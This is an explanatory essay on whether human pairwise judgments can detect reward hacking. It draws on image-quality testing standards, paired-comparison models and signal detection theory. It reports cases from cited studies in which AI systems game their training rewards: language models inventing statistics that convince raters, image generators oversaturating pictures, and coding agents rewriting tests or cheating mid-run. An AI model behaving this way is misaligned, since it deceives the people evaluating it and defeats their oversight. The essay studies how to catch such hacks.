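# How far human pairwise judgments can be trusted to detect reward hacking

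## Reward hacking, pairwise judgments and the meaning of ground truth

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system in training earns a higher score by exploiting flaws in how its developers measure its work, without getting better at the job they wanted done. It usually happens in reinforcement learning, where a system receives a number for each output and shifts towards whatever earned high numbers. Developers can rarely put a number on what they want, so they use a stand-in, the proxy reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the danger as models converging on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward".

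Researchers often check whether a rising score reflects real improvement by showing people two outputs, perhaps one from before training and one from after, and asking which is better. They treat the answer as ground truth, the label they check other measurements against. How far that answer can be trusted depends a lot on the kind of hack.

Image generation gives the plainest example. To make a generator produce attractive pictures, developers often train it against a reward model, a second network that has learned from human choices to predict which picture people would prefer. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that HPSv2, the second version of a widely used reward model called HPS, gives higher scores to bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours. People also like vivid colours, up to a point. But when Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on HPS in *Understanding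 Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, the score rose while the pictures became so saturated that they looked unreal. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a similar run in which the HPSv2 score was still rising when the images collapsed, about 160 steps into training.

The text example comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward learned from human judgments. Before RLHF, a language model chose the wrong one of two answers to a question about open-access publishing. After RLHF, it supported the same wrong answer with what Wen and colleagues call fabricated statistical evidence, including monetary figures for the British and Australian economies. A human rater agreed with it and gave the statistics as a reason.

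### Goal, approval and proxy

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are all present in these examples. The intended goal is what developers want, such as a correct answer; establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do at scale. Human approval is the judgment ordinary raters give when they have a few minutes and no special help. The trained proxy is the automatic score that the system learns from, typically a reward model fitted to human choices between pairs of outputs, and it is the only one of the three that training directly optimizes.

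Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy reward. If one imagines all three quantities on a common scale, and puts human approval between the other two, the gap splits in two:

goal − proxy = (goal − approval) + (approval − proxy)

In the case of the over-saturated pictures, the gap is between the proxy and human approval. The reward model gives a high score to pictures people dislike, so raters can expose the hack by comparing them with earlier ones. With the invented statistics, the proxy and approval rise together, and the whole discrepancy is between approval and the goal. Raters can't expose this hack because their own approval is part of the error. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help, because a thousand raters give a more precise estimate of approval than ten do but no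 more information about how far it is from the goal.

There are reasons to expect that raters can catch many hacks. Wen and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly used simple proxies, such as the number of words a summary shares with a reference text, and that a system could satisfy these with barely readable summaries. They add that a system in training receives only the proxy score, not the raters' verdicts, so an exploit that also fools people has to carry over to judges the system was not tuned against. However, modern reward models learn from people. If raters are susceptible to confident rhetoric, the reward model probably will be too, and the same trick will work on both.

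Much of the research nonetheless treats human approval as the goal itself. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, say that reward hacking occurs when reward scores increase yet humans judge the images to be worse. Taken literally, this definition excludes any hack that the judges don't notice. The researchers also call diagnosis by human visual inspection unreliable and hard to quantify, yet they support their own method with a human win rate of nearly 80%. These positions are consistent if human votes on overall quality are more reliable than inspecting images for hacking, but that assumption needs testing. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues more generally that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job, and that researchers in both fields want their scores to agree with those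 of human raters.

The same kind of vote is sometimes used both to train a model and to test it. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million pairwise votes from Arena, a public website where people compare AI outputs, and then had Arena's users vote on the finished image generators. They describe preference training alone as "largely blind" to properties that pairwise votes seldom reflect, such as whether the picture contains every object the user asked for, and they added separate automatic checks to compensate. Without such checks, neither training nor the final test would penalize a fault that rarely sways a vote.

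People can still serve as judges despite these problems. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five people, with no time limit, produced the answer key for each question. Human approval depends on the time, knowledge and materials that raters have, and under good enough conditions it may come very close to the goal.

### What a rater would have to see

An exploit is a feature of an output that earns undeserved reward. Some exploits, such as garish colour or unreadable text in a summary, are visible at a glance.

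Others are visible only on careful inspection. Hong and colleagues found distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs in images from every reward they tested. Ban and colleagues show a picture with garbled lettering on a napkin, though the prompt had asked for no text. A viewer who looks at the whole scene for three seconds may well miss the lettering, while one who knows to check the napkin will find it. The equivalent in prose is a small causal fallacy in an otherwise coherent argument.

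Garbled lettering is visible in a single image, but Ban and colleagues' generator also drifted towards photographic realism when users had asked for a cartoon or a storybook illustration. It can be hard to tell from one image whether the realism is excessive. The drift is much easier to judge next to a picture that the original model made from the same prompt. Pairing can therefore help, provided that one of the two pictures comes from the original model, but two pictures that have drifted equally far would hide the problem.

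Some exploits leave nothing to see in the output. A coding agent, a system that writes and runs programs by itself, may rewrite the test meant to check its work and hand in code that looks ordinary. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure? (2026)* uses an AI judge that reads the final code without the record of the agent's actions, and notes that the judge's verdict reflects the submission and not the process behind it. In the runs that *BenchShield* (2026) covers, agents did legitimate work first and began to cheat partway through, so a check of the final answer missed the exploit. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two AI judges agreed that 681 runs contained reward hacking. In 272 of those, about two in five, neither judge thought the exploit was directly visible in what the agent submitted. These figures give only a rough idea of scale, since they are based on the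 evidence that AI judges cited on one set of tasks, and a human reader might do better or worse.

False claims are also invisible to a rater who lacks the source needed to check them. The categories in *HARVE* (2026) include legal answers that cite fake cases or statutes, and answers that cite real ones that do not support the point. On the page, a fake case looks just like a real one. A rater with a law library and half an hour could catch it, as a rater with the agent's log could catch the rewritten test, so whether an exploit is invisible depends partly on what the rater has available.

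Raters may not object to a hack even when they can see it. Wang and colleagues sort hacks by what the system exploits, from surface features up to the tools and tests around it. Their surface features include excessive length and flattery. Raters often approve of these, even though anyone can see that an answer is long or that it agrees with the user.

### Choosing the better output and noticing a fault

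A pairwise judgment is a rater's choice of the better of two outputs. On Arena, a visitor types a request, two models answer, and the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and only votes on anonymous models count towards the official rankings. LMArena, as the site was then called, explained that visitors can also call a tie or decide that neither response is good enough. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into ratings on one scale. Researchers run similar comparisons on a smaller scale. For example, the interface in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) displays the prompt with the competing images, allows ties, and asks separately about visual quality and the accuracy of any text in the image.

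Asking a rater which of two outputs is better is a poor substitute for asking whether either has something wrong with it. Suppose a rater compares two pictures of a violinist, one with beautiful light and a six-fingered hand, the other dull but anatomically correct. If the rater picks the first, the vote doesn't show whether they missed the sixth finger or saw it and cared more about the light. If they pick the second, they may have done so for a reason unrelated to the hand. If both violinists have six fingers, the vote contains no information about fingers.

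*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in AI writing, asks people to identify errors rather than vote between responses. Two native speakers read each response separately, highlight any passage they think is wrong, label the type of error, explain it and grade how serious it is. Validators then review the highlighted passages, and the dataset includes only those that all validators agree are errors. This takes far more labour than a vote. People asked to find faults may also find some that are not there, though the validation stage offers some protection against that.

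*REPA* (2025) uses an intermediate design. Annotators see two responses and say which is better overall and on each of ten error types, including truthfulness and self-contradiction. They can also answer "both are bad", which preserves some of the information a forced choice would lose. But a narrower question can also keep a fault from being recorded. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) tells raters to compare fluency and ignore the accuracy of the content. This is reasonable for a study of fluency, but it means that an invented fact should not affect the votes. A statement that people preferred one system's outputs is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the question.

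### How researchers score outputs and raters

An absolute rating is a score for one output on a fixed scale, such as bad to excellent, with no rival beside it. Engineers who test video have long kept the two formats apart: the ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) lists absolute category rating and pair comparison as separate methods. (The ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and it approved a new edition in July 2026.)

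A win rate is the share of pairwise judgments that one system wins against another, so 50% means the two are evenly matched. The win rates in Ban and colleagues' main comparisons come from AI judges, and human votes appear only in their Arena scores.

A miss is a fault that the rater fails to notice, and a false alarm is a fault that the rater reports where there is none. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs contain an exploit, and a rater flags 7 of those 10 along with 9 of the 90 clean ones. The miss rate is 3 in 10, or 30%, and the false-alarm rate is 9 in 90, or 10%. Both matter, and *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, describes the ideal detector as one that finds every instance and raises no false alarms on legitimate solutions. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that a rater accepts as correct, which is a miss in the terms used here. Calculating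 either rate requires knowing beforehand, from a better source than preference votes, which outputs contain the fault.

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same label. Raters sometimes agree by chance, so researchers often subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The calculation is the same for two people as for a person and a classifier. Ban and colleagues compared human labels with an automatic classifier's labels for 400 prompts in three categories, and the two matched on 77.8%. Given how often each category came up, chance would produce about 34.4% agreement, so the corrected figure is (0.778 − 0.344) ÷ (1 − 0.344), or 0.66.

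High agreement between raters does not guarantee accuracy. Gehrmann had AI models decide whether a source article supports a summary, a task on which human raters had agreed with one another 73% of the time. Two of the models agreed with each other in 89% of cases, but each matched the human labels in less than 75% of cases. People can also share a blind spot, and if every rater believes the invented statistics, they will agree perfectly and all be wrong.

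### Four choices in the design of a test

Whoever designs a human test determines, deliberately or not, how likely the raters are to catch an exploit. The designer decides whether to show raters what flaws such as a duplicated limb or a fabricated citation look like, and whether to check that they can find them. The designer also sets the viewing conditions, which include the size and quality of the image, the time allowed, and access to a reference picture, a source document or the log of a run. Raters may be asked to compare two outputs or to give each an absolute rating. Their fatigue depends on how many items they must judge in a sitting, and on how many dull, faultless ones they see before one that contains an exploit.

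The ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) is an international standard, still in force, for running such tests on television pictures. Crowdsourced votes on AI outputs are collected under much looser conditions. Wen and colleagues describe the voters as often untrained and anonymous, and as spending perhaps a minute on each judgment.

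## What image-quality standards require of a human test

Engineers have relied on human judges of picture quality for as long as they have broadcast television. The ITU's standard for television pictures, BT.500, dates from 1974. It is for laboratories that want to know whether viewers can see the damage, or "impairment", that a compression or transmission system does to a picture, and how much it bothers them. *Subjective Testing Facilities*, a guide from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory, gives the basic reason for such rules, which is that the way a researcher asks for an opinion can influence the answer. The ITU explains some of its rules, and the reasons for most of the others are fairly easy to guess.

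### Who may judge, and how many

A formal test needs at least 15 observers. With fewer, researchers should label the study "informal". The right number depends on how sensitive the method is and how big an effect the researchers are after. The ITU's formula for the uncertainty of an average score shows why. The 95% confidence interval is

mean ± 1.96 × S / √N

where S is the standard deviation of the scores and N is the number of observers. If S is 0.8 on a five-point scale, 15 observers locate the average to within about 0.4 of a point, and 5 observers to within 0.7. Getting down to 0.2 takes about 60.

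P.910, the ITU's standard for online and multimedia video, gives the smallest difference that panels of different sizes can reliably detect with absolute ratings. According to Fora Soft, a video software company that quotes the 2023 edition, a panel of 24 rarely detects a difference smaller than 0.5 points, a panel of 15 rarely detects one smaller than 0.7, and a panel of six rarely detects one smaller than 1.5. If a quarter of viewers notice a fault and each takes off two points, the average falls by half a point, which a panel of 15 would probably miss.

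Observers also take an eye test and a colour-vision test before they start. Someone who can't resolve fine detail or tell red from green will miss artefacts for reasons unrelated to the system. Naderi and Cutler (2022), in *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment*, gave a full colour-vision test to 300 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and found that 6% were colour blind. At that rate, a panel of 15 would include about one colour-blind person.

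The ITU says that nobody who has worked on the system closely enough to know it in detail should judge it. It doesn't say why, but such a person knows which artefacts the system leaves and where to find them, and probably also wants it to do well. Other experts, meaning people who know the kinds of artefact the system may introduce, can take part. The rule has a drawback when the aim is to find exploits, because the developers may be the people best placed to spot them. Researchers should report how expert their panel was, because there is evidence that skill affects the results even among non-experts.

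### Training and the session

Before scoring, observers learn the method, the scale, the timing and the types of fault they are likely to encounter. They see examples covering the whole range of impairments, on pictures that aren't in the test but would show damage about as readily. But examples might lead observers to look only for the faults shown. To guard against this, Naderi and Cutler's instructions include sample videos of three kinds of damage, then warn that faults may be of other kinds and may affect only one area or moment of a clip.

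A session should last no more than half an hour, to limit fatigue. In one common method, a viewer sees the original for ten seconds, a grey screen for three and the processed version for ten, then votes during another grey screen lasting five to eleven seconds. That allows at most 50 or 60 judgments in a session, and fewer if the session includes instructions. The ITU says that showing each clip for longer than ten seconds doesn't seem to help people grade it.

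The first session opens with about five dummy presentations. Observers score them as usual, but the analyst discards the scores because people need a few examples before their opinions settle. Later sessions open with about three dummies.

The remaining items come in random order, arranged so that tiredness and adaptation balance out across sessions. If one system's pictures all came last, the viewers' fatigue would affect only that system's scores. When the two pictures in a pair are shown one after the other on a single screen, each should come first equally often. Some items appear twice so that the researcher can identify unreliable viewers, such as someone who gives a picture 4 and later gives it 2, without knowing which score was right.

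### The room, the screen and the pictures

Laboratory viewing takes place in low light, on a screen whose brightest white is between 70 and 250 candelas per square metre. An inactive screen should have at most 2% of that luminance, and the wall behind it about 15%. Stray light washes out the dark parts of a picture and hides defects there. A second set of conditions imitates a living room, with more light falling on the screen, though the ITU made these slightly more demanding than a typical home. Laboratories that use ordinary televisions have to switch off the built-in image processing, which could add new artefacts or smooth out the ones under test.

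The recommended viewing distance is the one at which neighbouring pixels are one minute of arc (about 0.00029 radians) apart at the viewer's eye, roughly the finest detail that normal eyesight can resolve. For a screen 1,080 pixels high, the distance is 1 ÷ (1,080 × 0.00029), or 3.2 times the height of the picture. A 4K screen has twice as many rows, so the distance is 1.6 times its height. Someone who sits twice as far back as recommended can no longer make out single pixels and may be unable to see a small artefact however carefully they look.

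The rules for choosing test pictures are the most relevant to hidden faults. New systems often do well on most scenes and badly on a few, so a laboratory that tests only easy scenes may find nothing wrong. The ITU calls it essential to include "critical" material, meaning scenes that are hard for the system. Researchers can allow for a scene's known difficulty when interpreting results, but they can't infer from easy scenes how the system would handle hard ones. The scenes shouldn't be absurdly hard, though, and should be ones a broadcaster might conceivably show. A test needs at least four scenes, half of them definitely critical and half moderately so. Fora Soft quotes P.910 as calling its scene-selection rules "lessons learned from subjective tests that failed".

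How hard a scene is depends on how the system works. A still picture full of detail may be too hard for a codec (a compression system) that treats each frame separately, but it is easy for one that reuses information from the previous frame. The tester therefore needs some idea of how the system might fail before choosing test scenes. This is usually possible with a compression system but may not be with a reward hack that nobody has noticed yet.

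Finally, the reference picture must have no defects, which the ITU calls crucial for stable results. The pair of six-fingered violinists would not meet this requirement.

### Scores that depend on what else was shown

People judge a picture partly by the other pictures they see with it. Four laboratories in different countries tested this by placing the same test conditions in two series, one mostly of lightly damaged pictures and the other mostly of badly damaged ones. According to the ITU's summary, a picture can score lower among lightly damaged pictures and higher among badly damaged ones. The laboratories tried three methods. Judgments shifted when viewers rated damage against a known original and when they used a comparison method, so showing pictures in pairs does not remove the problem. In the third method, which resisted the effect, viewers scored both the original and the processed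 picture without knowing which was which, and the analysts used only the difference between the two scores.

The standard uses anchoring to reduce differences in how observers score quality. Each session should cover the full range of quality, or at least include some examples from the extremes. Researchers can point these out as the best and worst cases, which the ITU calls direct anchoring, or scatter them through the session unannounced, which is indirect anchoring. Either way, observers see roughly how good and how bad the quality gets, so a middling score is more likely to mean the same thing to all of them.

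The ITU warns against treating scores from most of its methods as absolute. An average of 4, nominally "good", means that the pictures looked good to that panel compared with the others it saw. An image generator that scores 3.9 in both March and June may have got worse in between, if the other pictures in the June test were worse too. When differences are small, the ITU considers it most reliable to test all the candidates together under identical conditions, and treats separate tests only as guidance.

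### When to reject an observer

BT.500 has a rule for removing careless or confused observers after the test. For each picture, the analyst first checks whether the panel's scores form a roughly bell-shaped distribution by calculating their kurtosis. This is the average fourth power of the scores' distances from the mean, divided by the square of their average squared distance. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, the distribution counts as normal, and any score at least two standard deviations from the mean is an outlier. Otherwise, a score must be at least √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations from the mean to be an outlier.

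The analyst then counts each observer's high outliers, P, and low outliers, Q, over the whole session. The observer goes if both of these hold:

(P + Q) / number of scores > 0.05

|P − Q| / (P + Q) < 0.3

Suppose one observer gives 200 scores, of which 8 are high outliers and 6 are low outliers. Outliers make up 14 ÷ 200, or 7%, of the scores, and the imbalance between high and low outliers is 2 ÷ 14, or 14%, so the analyst rejects the observer. A second observer also gives 200 scores, with 14 low outliers and no high ones. The outlier share is again 7%, but the imbalance is 14 ÷ 14, or 100%, so the analyst keeps this observer.

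The rule therefore removes erratic people and keeps consistently severe ones, which makes sense for comparing systems. Random scores are too high about as often as too low, so they add only noise. A consistently harsh person lowers every system's average by a similar amount, which leaves the differences between systems more or less intact.

The ITU restricts the rule for removing participants with outlying scores to small panels of non-experts, with fewer than about 20 people. Analysts may apply it only once per experiment, because each removal tends to narrow the spread of the remaining scores, and a second pass could make ordinary scores count as outliers. If anyone is removed, the researchers should publish the averages from before and after.

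Suppose 14 people give a picture 5 and one person, the only one to notice a sixth finger, gives it 2. The mean is 4.8, the standard deviation 0.77 and the kurtosis about 13, so the wider limit of √20 (about 4.5) standard deviations applies. The dissenting score is 2.8 points below the mean, or 3.6 standard deviations, so it doesn't count as an outlier. No single score could exceed this limit on a panel of fewer than 22 people, because the furthest one score can lie from the mean of N scores is (N − 1)/√N standard deviations. The rule therefore keeps the dissenting score, but the mean of 4.8 still makes the picture look almost perfect.

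Another of the standard's screening methods is more likely to reject this person. It correlates each observer's scores with the panel's averages and rejects anyone whose correlation is below 0.7 or 0.85, depending on the test method (or below a lower limit if the whole panel agrees poorly). Suppose the panel's averages for ten clips are 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. One observer gives exactly these scores, except for a 1 on one of the two best clips, where only this observer has spotted a fault. The correlation falls to 0.63, and the observer is rejected if the rest of the panel agrees well. A viewer who marked every clip one grade too low would still have a perfect correlation, as long as the scale had room for the lower scores.

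For crowdsourced tests and other difficult conditions, the ITU recommends a gentler technique that keeps every observer but gives inconsistent ones less weight. It subtracts each observer's estimated bias, then weights their scores by one over the square of their inconsistency, so someone twice as inconsistent as the others gets a quarter of the weight. Here too, a person who sees what the others miss looks inconsistent, because the technique estimates the truth from the panel's own scores. Weighting by consistency is reasonable if everyone can see the fault and people differ mainly in carefulness, but it is risky for subtle exploits because the dissenter may be the only one who is right.

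### Phones, crowds and experts

BT.500 is designed for laboratory tests, but most people no longer watch video in laboratory-like conditions. *History of ITU-T Rec. P.910 and P.913* (Pinson, 2025) reports that by 2014 the techniques in BT.500 and P.910 were obsolete because they didn't reflect the move from cathode-ray televisions to digital monitors and mobile devices. The ITU first put new methods into a separate standard, then merged it into P.910 once experts trusted them. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Subjective Video Quality Test Standards* describes BT.500 as emphasizing control and P.910 as emphasizing flexibility.

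The ITU's 2023 edition of P.910 covers both controlled and uncontrolled environments. It has provisions for pilot studies, fatigue and breaks, and lists the information that researchers must report. Vision screening before the test is optional. *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)* (Pérez, Janowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol in which a few observers rate everything repeatedly. Repetition can average out a person's inconsistency, but it adds little if that person overlooks the same fault every time.

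The ITU's P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), covers only recorded speech, but it lets participants listen on their own devices, in their own surroundings. Because the researcher can't control the room, the task has to include checks on it. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, built a version with a hearing test, a check that both earphones work, and four pairs of recordings whose differences a listener should be able to hear in a suitable room. They also mixed two kinds of question in with the real ones. Trapping questions state which score to choose, to catch people who aren't paying attention. Gold questions use recordings whose quality the researchers already know.

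With these checks, crowd scores came close to laboratory ones. Across 50 kinds of degraded telephone speech, the crowd and laboratory averages had a correlation of 0.95. In another test, run on five separate days with different people, scores from listeners who passed the gold question correlated at 0.995 between days, against 0.82 for those who failed it. This difference somewhat overstates the benefit of filtering, because the two groups differed in size and averages over fewer people are noisier.

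Naderi and Cutler later built a similar system for video, based on P.910. Viewers hold a credit card against the screen so that the software can work out the size of a pixel. They also count faint grey shapes to show that the screen and lighting are adequate, and compare blurred pictures to show that they are sitting at the right distance. Each session lasts less than 15 minutes. In five runs with the same clips, the researchers discarded an average of 29% of submissions for failing the checks.

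These checks catch inattention and bad equipment well, but they measure the ability to spot subtle faults less well. The gold clips in the video system are either excellent or bad. A viewer who passes can tell the two apart and is probably paying attention, but may still be unable to find a duplicated limb in the background of an attractive picture. Testing for that ability would require gold items with faults about as subtle as those the study is meant to detect.

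The expert viewing protocol, an annex to BT.500, relaxes the rules in a different way. It needs only nine viewers, all experts in the subject. They don't have to take an eye test, and they can work in a quiet office if the lighting and viewing distance are right. Sessions last up to 20 minutes. The experts see the original and then two processed versions, and score each version from 0 to 10. The scale separates faults visible "somewhere" from faults visible "everywhere", so a slightly perceptible fault in one corner scores 9 and the same fault all over the picture scores 8. Most of the other scales lack this distinction, which would be useful for scoring local faults such as garbled lettering on a napkin.

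The ITU allows the protocol when there is no time or money for a full test, and treats the result as a preliminary ranking. To check the protocol, the organizers of two trials at a meeting of video-coding specialists recruited 30 and 32 experts and compared the rankings from panels of 9, 12, 15 and 18. The smaller panels ranked some items differently from the panel of 18, although the scores differed only slightly. The ITU calls the 18-person result "a sort of 'ground truth'" for this comparison, but agreement with it shows only that the ranking from nine experts can be used to predict the ranking from 18.

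### Known processing and unknown faults

These standards come from tests in which the laboratory knows how it has altered the picture. In many of the methods, it passes an original through a system and shows viewers both versions, so the system caused any difference between them. Even when viewers see a single picture with no reference, the experimenter normally knows which processing produced it. The newer JPEG AIC-3 standard (ISO/IEC, 2026) likewise deals with image compression. A picture that an AI system generates from a written prompt has no original, and even a picture from the same model before training may have faults of its own.

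The scales also reflect this setting. On the usual impairment scale, the top grade means that the viewer can see no damage, so, as Fora Soft points out, a processed clip that looks better than its original can't score higher. The comparison scale runs from "much worse" to "much better", so viewers can rate the processed clip above the original. An exploit that people find attractive, such as moderately boosted colour, would therefore go unrecorded on the impairment scale but count as an improvement on the comparison scale.

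BT.500's stated purpose is to anticipate the reactions of people who might watch a system's output. This is what we earlier called human approval, and a test that follows every rule should measure it well. The standard does not address whether approval matches the intended goal. The ITU also declines to name a best method among those it recommends, and says that relying heavily on any single one may be unwise.

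One little-noticed format in BT.500 tests detection. The experimenter shows an observer two pictures, only one of which has a particular impairment, and asks which one has it. The test measures the observer's accuracy or speed, not preference. According to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, the companion standard P.912 takes a similar approach to practical tasks such as reading number plates. A researcher could use the same design to measure how often raters miss an invented citation or a sixth finger, but would have to know about the fault beforehand to insert it.

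## Theory of what a pairwise vote can reveal

Much of the appeal of preference votes is that the researcher doesn't need to know about a fault beforehand. But the votes may show very little about a fault that nobody has told the raters to look for.

Suppose a developer trains a writing assistant on a reward model. Its answers become more polished, and 5% of them now contain an exploit, a citation to a study that doesn't exist. Raters compare each new answer with the original model's answer to the same question, and the original model never invents citations. When the new answer is clean, raters prefer it 60% of the time. When it contains an invented citation, 40% of raters notice and choose the other answer, and the rest vote as they would have anyway. The new model's win rate is

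(0.95 × 0.60) + (0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60) = 0.588

or 58.8%. If raters noticed every invented citation, it would be 57%. Even perfect vigilance costs the model only three points, because 19 answers in 20 have nothing wrong with them.

About 250 votes would normally be enough to show that the new model beats the old one. Finding the effect of the exploit is much harder. To distinguish a win rate q from a win rate p, with an 80% chance of success and a two-sided 5% test, each group needs about

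n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

votes. For 60% and 58.8%, that comes to about 26,000 per group. If raters caught everything, so that the figures were 60% and 57%, it would still take about 4,200.

The calculation also assumes that the developer can get the 60% figure from a second model that is equally polished but doesn't invent citations. Usually there is no such model, and without one, a win rate of 58.8% could just as well come from an honest model that is slightly less polished.

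### From votes to a scale

Researchers usually convert win rates into scores, using one of two models. The older comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), who wanted to measure things with no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone supposed that an observer's impression of a specimen varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. The general law is

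S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impressions vary, and r is the correlation between the two impressions in a single judgment. x₁₂ is the share of votes preferring specimen 1, converted to the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It is 0 for a 50% share and 0.25 for a 60% share.

The general law has too many unknowns to be practical. In the simplest version, Case V, impressions of every specimen vary equally and independently, so r is zero. With σ as the unit, the law becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling", but image researchers commonly use it.

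The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive "worth", π, and sets

P(1 beats 2) = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂)

In the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 60% means that the new assistant has 1.5 times the worth of the original, and 58.8% means 1.43 times. Bradley (1982) notes in *Paired Comparisons* that Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess in 1929, and that it gives very similar results to Thurstone's. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A will beat C 69.2% of the time, and Thurstone's Case V predicts 69.4%.

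Image researchers often measure the gap between two items in just noticeable differences. In *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, Men, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain that at a gap of one unit, half of observers detect which picture is better. The other half guess, and half of those guess right, so 75% choose the better picture. A gap of two units gives about 91%. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.38 units and a 58.8% win rate to 0.33, so the exploit moves the model by about 0.05 units. Men and colleagues treat a difference below about 0.21 units as a very small effect, which takes many votes to measure.

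An even vote doesn't show that two outputs are alike, or that raters failed to see a difference between them. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) gives the example of a blurred picture and a noisy one. Anybody can tell them apart, but if they are equally bad, the votes split evenly and the scale puts them in the same place. The paper therefore prefers to call the scale's unit a "just objectionable difference", because the name "just noticeable difference" can mislead.

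### One dimension and independent votes

Both models give each item a single number for quality. The assistant's answers differ in at least two ways, polish and honesty, and the number has to combine them. Bradley found that the model usually fits data from food and consumer tests. When it failed, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and an exploit may well be such a characteristic.

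The analyst can test whether a single scale explains the votes by fitting the scores, using them to predict the vote in each pair, and comparing the predictions with the actual votes. If t systems have all been compared with one another, the number of independent checks is (t − 1)(t − 2)/2. Two systems allow no checks, so a before-and-after comparison fits perfectly whatever the raters were responding to. A third system allows one. Raters might prefer the new assistant to the original, the original to a rival, and the rival to the new assistant, which no single scale can reproduce. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk attribute such circles to different aspects of quality prevailing in different comparisons. The developer could infer from a circle that something besides overall quality is affecting the votes, but not whether it is an exploit or a matter of taste.

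A single scale can also hide disagreement between people. Bradley describes two tasters who compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. One chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons and the other chose it in 7 of 10. When their votes are pooled, the three diets win 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like indifference. Thurstone also warned against applying his law of comparative judgment to a group split by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen". A group of raters is split in the same way if only some of them notice an invented citation, and the pooled score averages over that difference.

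The usual analysis also treats every vote as independent, although each rater's habits affect all of their votes. If each rater votes 50 times, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of just 0.02, the votes contain about half as much information as the same number from separate people. The number of votes needed per group would then rise from 26,000 to about 52,000.

### Sensitivity and criterion

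Thurstone's model describes choosing between two things. Signal detection theory also covers judging whether a single item has a fault. Electrical engineers developed the theory in the early 1950s (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022, *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*). In a typical experiment, listeners heard noise, sometimes with a faint tone in it, and said whether the tone was present.

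The theory separates two influences on the answer. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the listener can tell tone plus noise from noise alone. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the listener wants before saying yes. If H is the share of real faults that a rater reports (one minus the miss rate) and F is the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, like Thurstone's x₁₂.

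Suppose the developer now shows raters one answer at a time and asks whether it contains an invented citation. They flag 40% of the answers that do and 5% of those that don't. Their sensitivity is −0.25 + 1.64, or 1.39, and their criterion is 0.95. A positive criterion means they are reluctant to report a fault. With the same sensitivity but a neutral criterion of zero, they would catch 76% of the invented citations and wrongly flag 24% of the clean answers. The 40% therefore partly reflects the raters' caution, which instructions or incentives might change.

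A forced choice removes the effect of a rater's caution. Suppose the developer shows two answers, says that exactly one contains an invented citation, and asks which. Even a rater who hates making accusations has to pick one, and will pick whichever looks more suspicious. The theory predicts that the same raters would be right about 84% of the time, assuming that an invented citation looks slightly odd even to raters who miss it. If raters either spot the problem or get no hint of it, the prediction falls to about 68%.

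Düvel and Kopiez note that a forced choice is still open to position bias, such as a tendency to pick the left-hand item. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* states that a forced choice is criterion-free only if the observer favours neither position. In that case, a sensitivity (d′) of 1 gives about 76% correct, so one unit of d′ nearly equals one just noticeable difference.

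An ordinary preference vote has the format of a forced choice but still depends on the rater's criterion. Nobody has told the rater that one answer contains a fault, and the question is about overall quality. A rater with a vague suspicion about a citation must set a criterion for how strong the suspicion has to be to outweigh better prose. The researcher can't measure that criterion from the votes, because they don't record hits and false alarms separately.

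### Asking about the fault directly

A developer could ask raters to flag faults instead of comparing answers, but most flags may be wrong when faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain an invented citation, and raters flag 20 of them. If they also flag 5% of the 950 clean answers, or about 48, then only 20 of the 68 flags (about 30%) are correct.

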